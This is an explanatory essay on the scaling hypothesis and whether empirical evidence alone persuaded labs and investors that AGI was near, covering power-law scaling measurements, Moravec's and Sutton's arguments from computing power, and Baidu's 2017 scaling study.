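# The scaling hypothesis and belief in near-term AGI: would the evidence alone have convinced labs and investors?

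## What the scaling hypothesis says

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come from training simple, general neural networks with far more computing power and data. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary slightly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, refers instead to most economically valuable work.

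For most of the 2010s the scaling hypothesis had few adherents. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recall in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was the dominant story in the tech world by the spring of 2023, after the AI lab OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model. Several of the people who did most to develop the hypothesis in the meantime also thought AGI might be a catastrophe, so it isn't obvious what persuaded labs and investors. The measurements may have been enough, in which case any competent lab or investor would have drawn the same conclusion a little later, or they may have looked like a forecast of AGI only to people who already expected it.

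### Networks, loss and power laws

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward. Each connection between units has a strength, called a parameter, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. Training starts with random parameter values. The network makes a prediction, then an algorithm scores the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading systems now use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of the input.

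A language model's training task resembles autocomplete. Given "the cat jumped on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure loss on text they held back from training, so memorizing the training text doesn't help.

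Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate a transformer's training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A transformer with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

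A scaling law relates these quantities through a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues, loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, provided that data was plentiful. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95. If a model has a loss of 3.00, twice the parameters bring it to 2.85, ten times to 2.52, and a hundred times to 2.11. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line. That line can be read as good news because the loss keeps falling, or as bad news because each further step requires a multiple of the parameters the last one did.

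The line can't go down forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets out the form that researchers now use most, in which loss is the sum of a constant floor, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Enlarging the network without training it on more text therefore soon brings little improvement.

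### One architecture, or many parts

People who believe in scale disagree about how much it can do alone. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen named the two positions in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong hypothesis is that researchers need only find one scalable architecture and train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak hypothesis is that scale matters a great deal, but AGI needs several components, something like the modules of a mammalian brain, and researchers must still invent each one before scaling it up.

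Branwen ascribed the strong view to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. This was an outsider's reading, and opinion within DeepMind was divided. Verdict reported that one of its scientists, Nando de Freitas, later declared "It's all about scale now!" OpenAI's own series of models seemed to be the best evidence for the strong view. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) points out that GPT could label text but not write it coherently, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differ, but GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. Many specialists remained unconvinced. In a spring 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that Bowman cites, 51% still agreed that some important problems would need strong built-in structure from human experts.

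A lab that holds the strong hypothesis should put its money into a single enormous training run, while one that holds the weak hypothesis should hire widely, run many projects, and expand whatever works. Both kinds of lab buy a lot of computers, so a large hardware bill doesn't show which hypothesis a lab's managers hold.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" and "strong" differently from Branwen. Their weak hypothesis is that loss follows a power law in compute, and their strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls. Branwen's two hypotheses concern what a lab has to build, which is what the labs disagreed about.

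### Three claims that often run together

The case for near-term AGI from scaling usually contains three claims: that larger models predict better, that better prediction leads to general intelligence, and that it will arrive soon enough to justify very large spending now.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) shows how easily the scaling laws merge with the claim that prediction brings intelligence. The statement from Anthropic, an AI lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, moves within a few lines from scaling laws to "general improvements in capabilities" and then to systems that may match people on most intellectual tasks within a decade. It also acknowledges that in 2019 logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities still seemed possible "walls" that could halt progress. The founders already had the scaling laws by then, and would have had no reason to worry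 about such walls if the laws had shown that prediction brings intelligence.

Scaling laws describe only whether larger models predict better, and they have done so well. Bowman reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's overall predictive performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of GPT-4's resources. But the pattern is easy to miss. When Lourie and colleagues trained small models with 4 or 16 settings (learning rate and the like) per model size, they could not make out a scaling law. The law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. A lab that ran only a few cheap experiments in 2018 could therefore have found no evidence of a scaling law.

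The link between prediction and intelligence rests on an argument. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made it in an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". On this view, memorized patterns can't cover text that a model has never seen, and the compact way to predict such text is to represent the grammar, facts and human reasons that produced it. A model with a low enough loss must therefore have something like understanding. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the argument doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so no result could count against it.

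Bowman compares a new large model to a "mystery box": the lab can be confident of getting something valuable but can't know what. AGI is a much more specific outcome, and the record of individual abilities is uneven. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The smooth loss curve did not show where that jump would occur. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18.

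Some of the jumps, however, come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when graders give credit for nearly correct answers. When the training data stays the same, models with equal loss also have equal abilities, a finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 work. Loss is therefore informative about ability, but nobody in 2020 could tell from a future model's loss what it would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open in their paper whether lower loss would improve performance on relevant language tasks.

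The claim about timing also requires a forecast of chips, money and research. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Without the growth in investment, it would grow about three-million-fold. The speed of progress therefore depends partly on how many investors already believe in it, so it matters who persuaded them.

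In hindsight, all three claims look safer than they were. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A funder in 2020 had no such results to consider. These results also do not settle the argument for the strong hypothesis, because recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

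### Who was worried, and what counts as being convinced

The risk-concerned researchers believed, before AGI was a common topic, that it could be catastrophic, and they let that belief guide their work. Dario Amodei is the clearest example. He co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, became a research leader at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic. Others include Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, whom Kaplan and colleagues thank for comments on the scaling-laws paper. Much of the discussion took place on the rationalist forums, which include LessWrong (a site for essays on reasoning), the more technical Alignment Forum, and related blogs. People there had been debating AI risk since the late 2000s, when most AI researchers considered the subject idle speculation. The two groups overlapped, but many forum readers never worked in a lab.

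A person or firm was convinced on empirical grounds alone if the belief that AGI was near came from measurements, published results or use of the systems, and would have formed without any argument from risk-concerned people. People's actual histories seldom fit this definition neatly. Jared Kaplan, who came to AI from an academic post at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on the slides of a talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, that he started in about 2018 and "slowly shifted". That sounds like persuasion by evidence, but it happened during work that Amodei was guiding. Risk-concerned researchers also produced some of the evidence, so without them there might have been less advocacy but also fewer results to convince anyone.

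A company can invest in larger models for profit without believing in AGI. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk investments", because a developer can estimate in advance what a given improvement will cost and compare that with its value in, for instance, a search engine. A useful test of whether spending reflects belief in AGI is whether it would still make sense if the models never became more than good tools. Public statements are no more reliable than spending as evidence of belief. Narayanan and colleagues observe that Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money.

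Four questions therefore apply to every lab and investor:

- What evidence was available to them, and when? Someone deciding in 2018 had no GPT-3 to try.
- What ties did they have to risk-concerned circles, through staff, funders, advisers or reading?
- What did they say about AGI, in public and, where records survive, in private?
- What did they spend, and could ordinary products have repaid it?

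If a lab had all the evidence and no such ties, a costly bet on AGI would support the view that the evidence was enough, and indifference would count against it. No single case can settle the question because, as Sarma and colleagues note, people with similar training who look at the same data inside the same organization often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### Main events, 2017 to 2023

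- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu report power laws across several kinds of task.
- 2018: OpenAI trains the first GPT, with 117 million parameters.
- 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. The computer scientist Richard Sutton publishes "The Bitter Lesson", an essay on the success of methods that exploit computing power. Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
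- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language models.
- May 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- 2022: DeepMind's Chinchilla study finds that many large models had trained on too little data for their size.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which reaches 100 million users in two months, by the count in *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026).
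- January 2023: Microsoft announces a further, multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

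## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the older argument from computing power

The argument that AI mainly needs bigger computers is decades older than the scaling laws. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student in Stanford's AI laboratory, made it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Octopuses and birds had evolved clever behavior separately from mammals, so Moravec doubted that intelligence was as hard to build as his colleagues assumed. He thought their machines were about a million times too small.

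### Moravec's brain arithmetic

Moravec estimated the gap in two ways. He first reckoned that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations (such as finding edges) on a million-point image every second. The laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe needed 160 seconds for one. He cut the resulting ratio of 1.6 million to 100,000 because a computer could skip some of the work. He then treated the whole brain as 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

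Moravec predicted from falling prices that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 1986. Electronics had become ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected microprocessors to speed this up to a factor of 1,000 over the next ten years.

His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might manage it if programmed well enough. He also proposed a test based on the idea that if only speed is missing, a slow computer should still get the right answer eventually. By Moravec's figures, a newer PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so somebody should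 have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision immediately.

Moravec partly answered this in his essay by comparing AI with early flight, where a strong engine could get a clumsy aeroplane off the ground and engineers could refine it afterwards. Similarly, researchers with fast machines could try many inefficient programs and keep whatever worked. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us when they will succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts they will need.

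Moravec, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a better-grounded estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina makes about ten million edge and motion detections per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He attributed AI's disappointing record to slow hardware. From 1960 to 1990 laboratories bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones, and the typical AI program had about a million instructions per second throughout.

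In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounted how his forecasts had moved:

| When he made it | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons labs | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
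| Mid-1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The last hardware forecast has held up well. High-end gaming graphics cards reached roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second in the early 2020s, though only on highly parallel work. The earlier forecasts did worse. Moravec mentions a cluster of Macintosh computers that delivered over 10 trillion operations per second in 2004 for about six million dollars. At that price, a million dollars bought more than the trillion operations per second he had once thought sufficient for human-level AI, but about 18 years later than he had predicted in 1976. Human-level AI still had not arrived, and by then he had raised his estimate of the computing power it needed a hundredfold. He could fairly reply that AI researchers didn't have access to such machines. Still, an estimate that changes this much is a poor guide for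 a funder deciding when to pay.

Moravec also misjudged who would pay. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human," he asked in 1998, and concluded that AI would have to wait until brain-scale computing cost about $1,000. The labs that built large language models didn't wait. In the 1970s he had made the opposite mistake, hoping for an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. He recalled that by the end of that decade it was clear there wouldn't be one. Funders had not paid for such an effort on the basis of an argument from computing power, with no impressive system to go with it.

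### What "The Bitter Lesson" argues

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws on the history of AI research rather than on estimates of the brain's computing power.

The essay starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, and in that case the only way to improve a program is to put more human knowledge into it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it then overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton gives four examples:

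- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and they were "not good losers".
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later. Search again mattered, and so did learning from self-play, in which the program plays against itself to learn how good a position is.
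- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used still less human knowledge and still more computation.
- **Computer vision.** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges or particular shapes. Neural networks replaced all of this and kept only a few built-in assumptions.

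Sutton derives a pattern from these cases. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He argues that the world is too complex for anyone to write down everything a mind knows about space, objects or other agents, so researchers should build in only the methods for finding such things out. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

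Some later evidence supports the pattern. According to Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson*, a review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, found "a strong adherence" to the essay's principles.

### From past victories to a date

The essay doesn't mention AGI. It has no measured curve from which a lab could predict how much ten times the computation would improve performance. It mentions natural language processing once, as a field that statistics and computation came to dominate, and makes no claim about language models.

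A reader could therefore accept all of "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019 and still think AGI was a century away. Progress in its examples was slow. Computer chess took about 40 years to reach the world champion's level, Go took another 20, and speech recognition was still improving decades after the DARPA competition. Sutton also picked his cases after the general methods had won, and all four were well-defined problems on which anyone could see who was ahead. It is unclear whether the pattern extends to a problem as open as general intelligence.

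"The Bitter Lesson" also doesn't tell a lab what to build. "Search and learning" covers game-playing agents as well as language models, and in 2019 the game-playing agents had the more famous successes. Nor does the essay recommend spending more. Its premise is that computation gets cheaper by itself, so a lab could follow the advice by choosing general methods and waiting.

Combining Sutton's claim that hardware decides the outcome with Moravec's estimates of when the hardware will arrive does produce a date. But McCarthy's objection that the right algorithm may be missing still applies, and Sutton evidently thinks it is still missing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he restated the lesson and said that AGI might take five, ten or even 20 years (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He told journalists the same day that the industry's median estimate was 2040, and that AGI could come ten years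 earlier or 20 years later (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

### Where the human effort went

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. Brooks argued that people still contributed knowledge to these systems, only in different ways. Image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the architecture for each problem and label the training images, and Brooks counted both as building in human knowledge.

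Sutton and Brooks disagree less about architecture than they seem to. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that vision networks have convolution and certain invariances built in, and he has since said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided these improve with computation. They therefore disagree about how much to build in, and Sutton's examples do show the amount shrinking. The point about labels applies less to language models, which learn from ordinary text. But people wrote that text, so Brooks's suspicion that human knowledge enters through the data still applies.

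Brooks also thought that a lack of money and chips would limit scaling. Training already cost more than universities could afford, which he called unsustainable, and he reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a chip lengthening from one year to 20. His prediction has not held up so far. Companies paid, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware now contributes least to the growth of effective compute. But Brooks was an expert who knew the same history as Sutton, and he concluded that the approach was close to its limits. He was not alone. At a National Academy of Sciences workshop on deep learning the week before, he wrote, designing structure for the task was "much more in vogue" than Sutton's view.

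### Sutton on large language models

Many people in the industry now regard language models as the best example of the bitter lesson, but Sutton has doubts. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that these models use massive computation but said that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He argued that they learn what a person would say but not what happens when they act. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing in their experience can show them that an answer was wrong, and they stop learning once training ends. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson.

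Patel asked why a lab couldn't start from a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but that in practice people who start with human knowledge get locked into it. In the same interview he described the bitter lesson, which the industry treats more like a law, as an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years."

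Patel responded that October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He accepted that the models' inability to keep learning is a real gap, but denied that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are fundamentally different. He compared pretrained models to fossil fuels because he saw both as a necessary intermediate stage. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models would reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton described.

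Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, questioned Sutton's comparison with animals. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* recounts Karpathy's argument that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already given them many of their abilities. Labs can't rerun evolution, so they imitate human text and get what Karpathy calls "ghosts or spirits" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which can become more animal-like over time. According to TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he conceded that the leading models lack the kind of single clean algorithm Sutton wants.

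Developments since then support Patel and Karpathy on the practical question. Much of the recent progress has come from applying reinforcement learning to pretrained language models, the combination that Sutton expected to disappoint. His claim about continual learning is harder to dismiss, and he has acted on it. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes Sutton's plan for an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Brooks had cited the same figure, the power a human brain uses, in arguing against Sutton.

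### Ties to risk circles, and influence on the labs

Sutton doesn't fit the description of a risk-concerned researcher, so this part of the case for scaling evidently didn't depend on worry about catastrophe. He told Patel that succession from humans to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable, and he encouraged people to "think positively about it" while allowing that some outcomes could be bad. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he traced the essay to his long experience of symbolic AI and mentioned that he had given a talk on the theme a year earlier.

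Moravec's case is more mixed. His 1976 essay predates organized concern about AI risk, and in 1998 he wrote cheerfully of machines rising like a flood while people built arks. But the 1998 paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a publication for people who hope to transcend human biology through technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote one of the best-known books on AI risk, announced it to a mailing list in March 1998 (*ANNOUNCEMENT*). Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power, including Moravec's, to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. So some of the people who kept Moravec's forecasts in circulation were later among those most worried about AI. Gwern Branwen also drew on the forecasts.

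Sutton's essay came too late to start OpenAI's bet on scale. By March 2019 the lab had already announced GPT-2, and Dario Amodei had made a similar claim in a 2017 document on compute. The essay could still have strengthened the resolve of people inside the labs or persuaded people who came later. Karpathy wrote in October 2025, in a post that MarketNews republished, that the essay has near-biblical status among language-model researchers, who use it to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *Ghosts vs. Animals*, Aronchick repeats a report that OpenAI told engineers to memorize the essay, but gives no source. Sonya Huang, an investor at Sequoia, told Sutton in 2026 that "bitter lesson pilled" may be the phrase she hears most in meetings.

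These accounts all date from years after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had made scaling respectable, and none names a training run, hire or investment that would not have happened without the essay. They are good evidence that the essay became the industry's shorthand for a belief in scale, but showing that it created the belief would take something like a 2019 budget or memo in which somebody changed course after reading it.

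## Baidu's scaling measurements of 2017

Fifteen months before Sutton's essay, which presented no measurements, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu published a large set of measurements of how a neural network's error falls as its training data grows, but they made no claim about AGI.

The work came from Baidu's AI lab in Silicon Valley. Kantrowitz writes in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Baidu had given the computer scientist Andrew Ng $100 million to research and deploy AI. Adam Coates, who led the lab, told Simonite in *35 Innovators Under 35* that its mission was to create technology that affects at least 100 million people.

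### What the researchers measured

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) complained that better network designs depended on "unreliable epiphany". They wanted to know how much improvement a company could count on from more data and larger models.

Baidu's researchers tested models on German-to-English translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading model and a large training set, shuffled the data and cut it into shards. Each shard was about twice as large as the one before, and the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. On each shard they trained versions of the model in many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time across many chips.

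The resulting errors followed a power law:

ε(m) ≈ α m^β

Here *m* is the number of training examples, ε is the error on new examples, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. Theorists had predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. The measured exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, so the error of real networks fell much more slowly with extra data than the theory implied.

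For translation the exponent was about −0.128. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2 to the power −0.128, or 0.915, a cut of about 8%. Halving the error takes 2 to the power 1/0.128, or roughly 225 times the data. The translation set had 4.5 million sentence pairs, so that would mean about a billion. The same arithmetic gives very different results for the other tasks:

| Task | Exponent | Cut from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
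|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (loss) | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters (loss) | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because language models are scored by a loss rather than a share of wrong answers, and that loss has a floor. The translation figure is also partly a projection. Models of one fixed size gave steeper curves but leveled off when they ran out of capacity, and the researchers could keep the error falling only by enlarging the model along with the data. For word prediction, 100 times the data needed about 24 times the parameters.

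Better designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent on word prediction. On character prediction, a better training algorithm cut the loss by about 5% at every data size, which by the formula is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. A company could therefore get the same gain from a fixed multiple of the data as from a clever idea. This is close to a measured version of the bitter lesson, though it may hold only for the designs that Baidu tried. Dario Amodei, who had worked at the lab, later told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that the slope would be different for the older recurrent networks than for transformers.

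### Earlier curves

Researchers had found similar curves before. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs on portions of a billion-word collection of text to choose between easily confused words. The errors appear to follow a power law. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) traces the general idea of studying power laws in model size back to at least the 1980s.

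*Deep Speech 2* (2015), a Baidu paper on speech recognition that Amodei co-wrote, was another precursor. It reported that word errors fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. But in its figures, the first tenfold increase, from 120 to 1,200 hours of speech, cut the error rate by 53%, from 29.2% to 13.8%, and the second, to 12,000 hours, cut it by 39%, to 8.5%. The model had 68 million parameters throughout, which may explain the slowdown. The paper concluded that a speech system would continue to improve with more labeled data.

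### A tool for products and chips

Hestness and colleagues presented their curves as a planning tool. If a model's error drifted above the predicted curve, its developers should suspect bad settings. They could save computation by comparing designs on small datasets and scaling up the best one. A company could estimate how much data and computation a given accuracy would require, and a chip designer could predict how much a faster chip would help. Hestness and colleagues stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling" but did not mention AGI. They discussed language models as useful parts of speech and translation systems.

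A 2018 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called the paper "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategy, and recommended using the power law to predict how much collecting more data would help. The post originally said that more data put a company on an exponential path of improvement, until a commenter pointed out that a power law has diminishing returns.

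The lab kept working on scaling. In a September conference talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) presented the curves as a way to predict accuracy and training time for models in "impactful products". A year later, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) made a much more ambitious projection. It collected the accuracy levels that experts would like products to have and used the curves to work out what reaching them would require.

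The language targets were close to the estimated limit of how well anyone can predict English. A word model would have to cut its loss from 3.37 to 2.48, which would need 100 times the data and almost 24 billion parameters. A character model would need 971 times the data and 146 billion parameters. On a single chip, one pass through the data would take 84 years for the word model and about 9,600 years for the character model. The authors showed how 2,048 chips and a more efficient design could cut the word model's time to about a week per pass. They advised hardware makers to build chips with more memory.

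The Baidu researchers had therefore described a language model nearly as large as GPT-3 months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. They asked what hardware their model would need, but do not seem to have considered what else a system that predicted English so well might be able to do.

### Why the curves didn't suggest AGI

The lab was not skeptical about scale. In *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), Ng said that computing power and data were behind much of the progress in machine learning, a view he called "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared big computers to a rocket engine and data to its fuel. He also said that computers that think like humans were much further off than some people believed, and that the "super-intelligence hype is overblown".

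Ng's reason was that nearly all the value came from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each example. He thought that methods for learning from unlabeled data were still at an early stage. In hindsight, language models were a way around his objection, because they need no labels. But the lab put them to a modest use in speech recognition. Greg Diamos, a co-author of the 2017 and 2019 papers, recalls in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024) that they served "basically as a spell check", which a lower loss would improve.

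Diamos's account of what the lab believed is quite different from the published record. He says the work began when a colleague, the materials scientist Jesse Engel, varied the settings of a speech system and found a simple relationship between its accuracy, its size and its data. Diamos, who by then led about 40 researchers, had them spend about a year trying to disprove the result, and they couldn't. He says it meant "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", and says of the implications that "we understood what they were".

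If this is accurate, some people at Baidu did draw a large conclusion from the measurements alone. But Diamos was speaking in 2024, after ChatGPT, and he misdates the 2017 paper to 2016. In his talk for Baidu, *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* (Diamos, 2019), he promised to explain why deep learning scales predictably and how to apply it to "important open problems", a much more modest aim. Researchers often keep their larger hopes out of papers and conference abstracts, so he may well have had such thoughts at the time, but there is no sign that Baidu spent money on them.

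### What Amodei saw

Diamos says that Amodei "really got it". Amodei came to the lab in November 2014 from cancer research at Stanford, with no background in machine learning. Baidu, which had plenty of data and chips, asked him to build the best speech recognition system he could. He told Patel that he was "just fiddling with some dials", and that the system improved consistently when he added layers, trained for longer or put in more data. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he told Fridman that he did not measure the pattern precisely and at first assumed it might be a quirk of speech recognition.

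Amodei changed his mind gradually. Shortly before OpenAI's founding he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen was general. He then saw it again in robotics and in the video game Dota, and GPT-1 convinced him that language was the place to apply it. He usually dates his conviction to between 2014 and 2017, although in an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, he named GPT-2 in 2019 as the decisive moment.

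By Amodei's own account, results persuaded him. But by 2005 he had already read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and some of the early work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk. Amodei says that what they described seemed far away at the time. Still, he knew the idea that machines might match human intelligence within his lifetime, which may have made it easier for him to see a speech recognition curve as part of something larger.

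Amodei says he was convinced by seeing the same pattern in one task after another. That explanation is also incomplete, because Hestness and colleagues saw the pattern in four tasks and measured it far more carefully. When Patel asked why so few people had extrapolated as he did, Amodei said that he didn't know and that it might have been random. He thought most researchers were concentrating on the problem in front of them.

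He had left Baidu for Google well before the 2017 paper and is not among its authors. He joined OpenAI in 2016.

### The argument over who was first

People later argued publicly over whether Baidu had found scaling laws before Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues at OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* covers the dispute. Amodei described the OpenAI paper to Fridman as the one that "first showed it". Diamos's speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, credits him with discovering scaling laws and writing the first paper on them two years before OpenAI.

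Other researchers have given Baidu a good deal of credit. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) names Hestness and colleagues as the first to study predictable scaling trends in neural networks. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* gives a more exact history, crediting Hestness and colleagues with bringing the phenomenon to the attention of a contemporary audience, Rosenfeld and colleagues with improving the fit by including model size, and Kaplan and colleagues with adding training compute. Baidu therefore has the better claim to the basic curve, including for language. OpenAI's version showed how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more training, which is more useful for planning a single enormous run.

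### What Baidu did next

Kantrowitz reports that people inside Baidu fought over control of the lab's technology and resources, that interference from powerful people in China then drove many researchers away, and that the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment. Some staff evidently continued the work, since the talks and the hardware projection date from 2018 and 2019. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) describes an early lead among Chinese companies that Alibaba, DeepSeek and others later threatened.

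Baidu had the measurements years before most of its competitors, and its known uses of them make sense for a company that wanted better products. This counts against the idea that a scaling law was enough to make competent people expect AGI. The shallow slope of Baidu's curve for word-level language models can't fully explain Baidu's response, because the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters is about as shallow.

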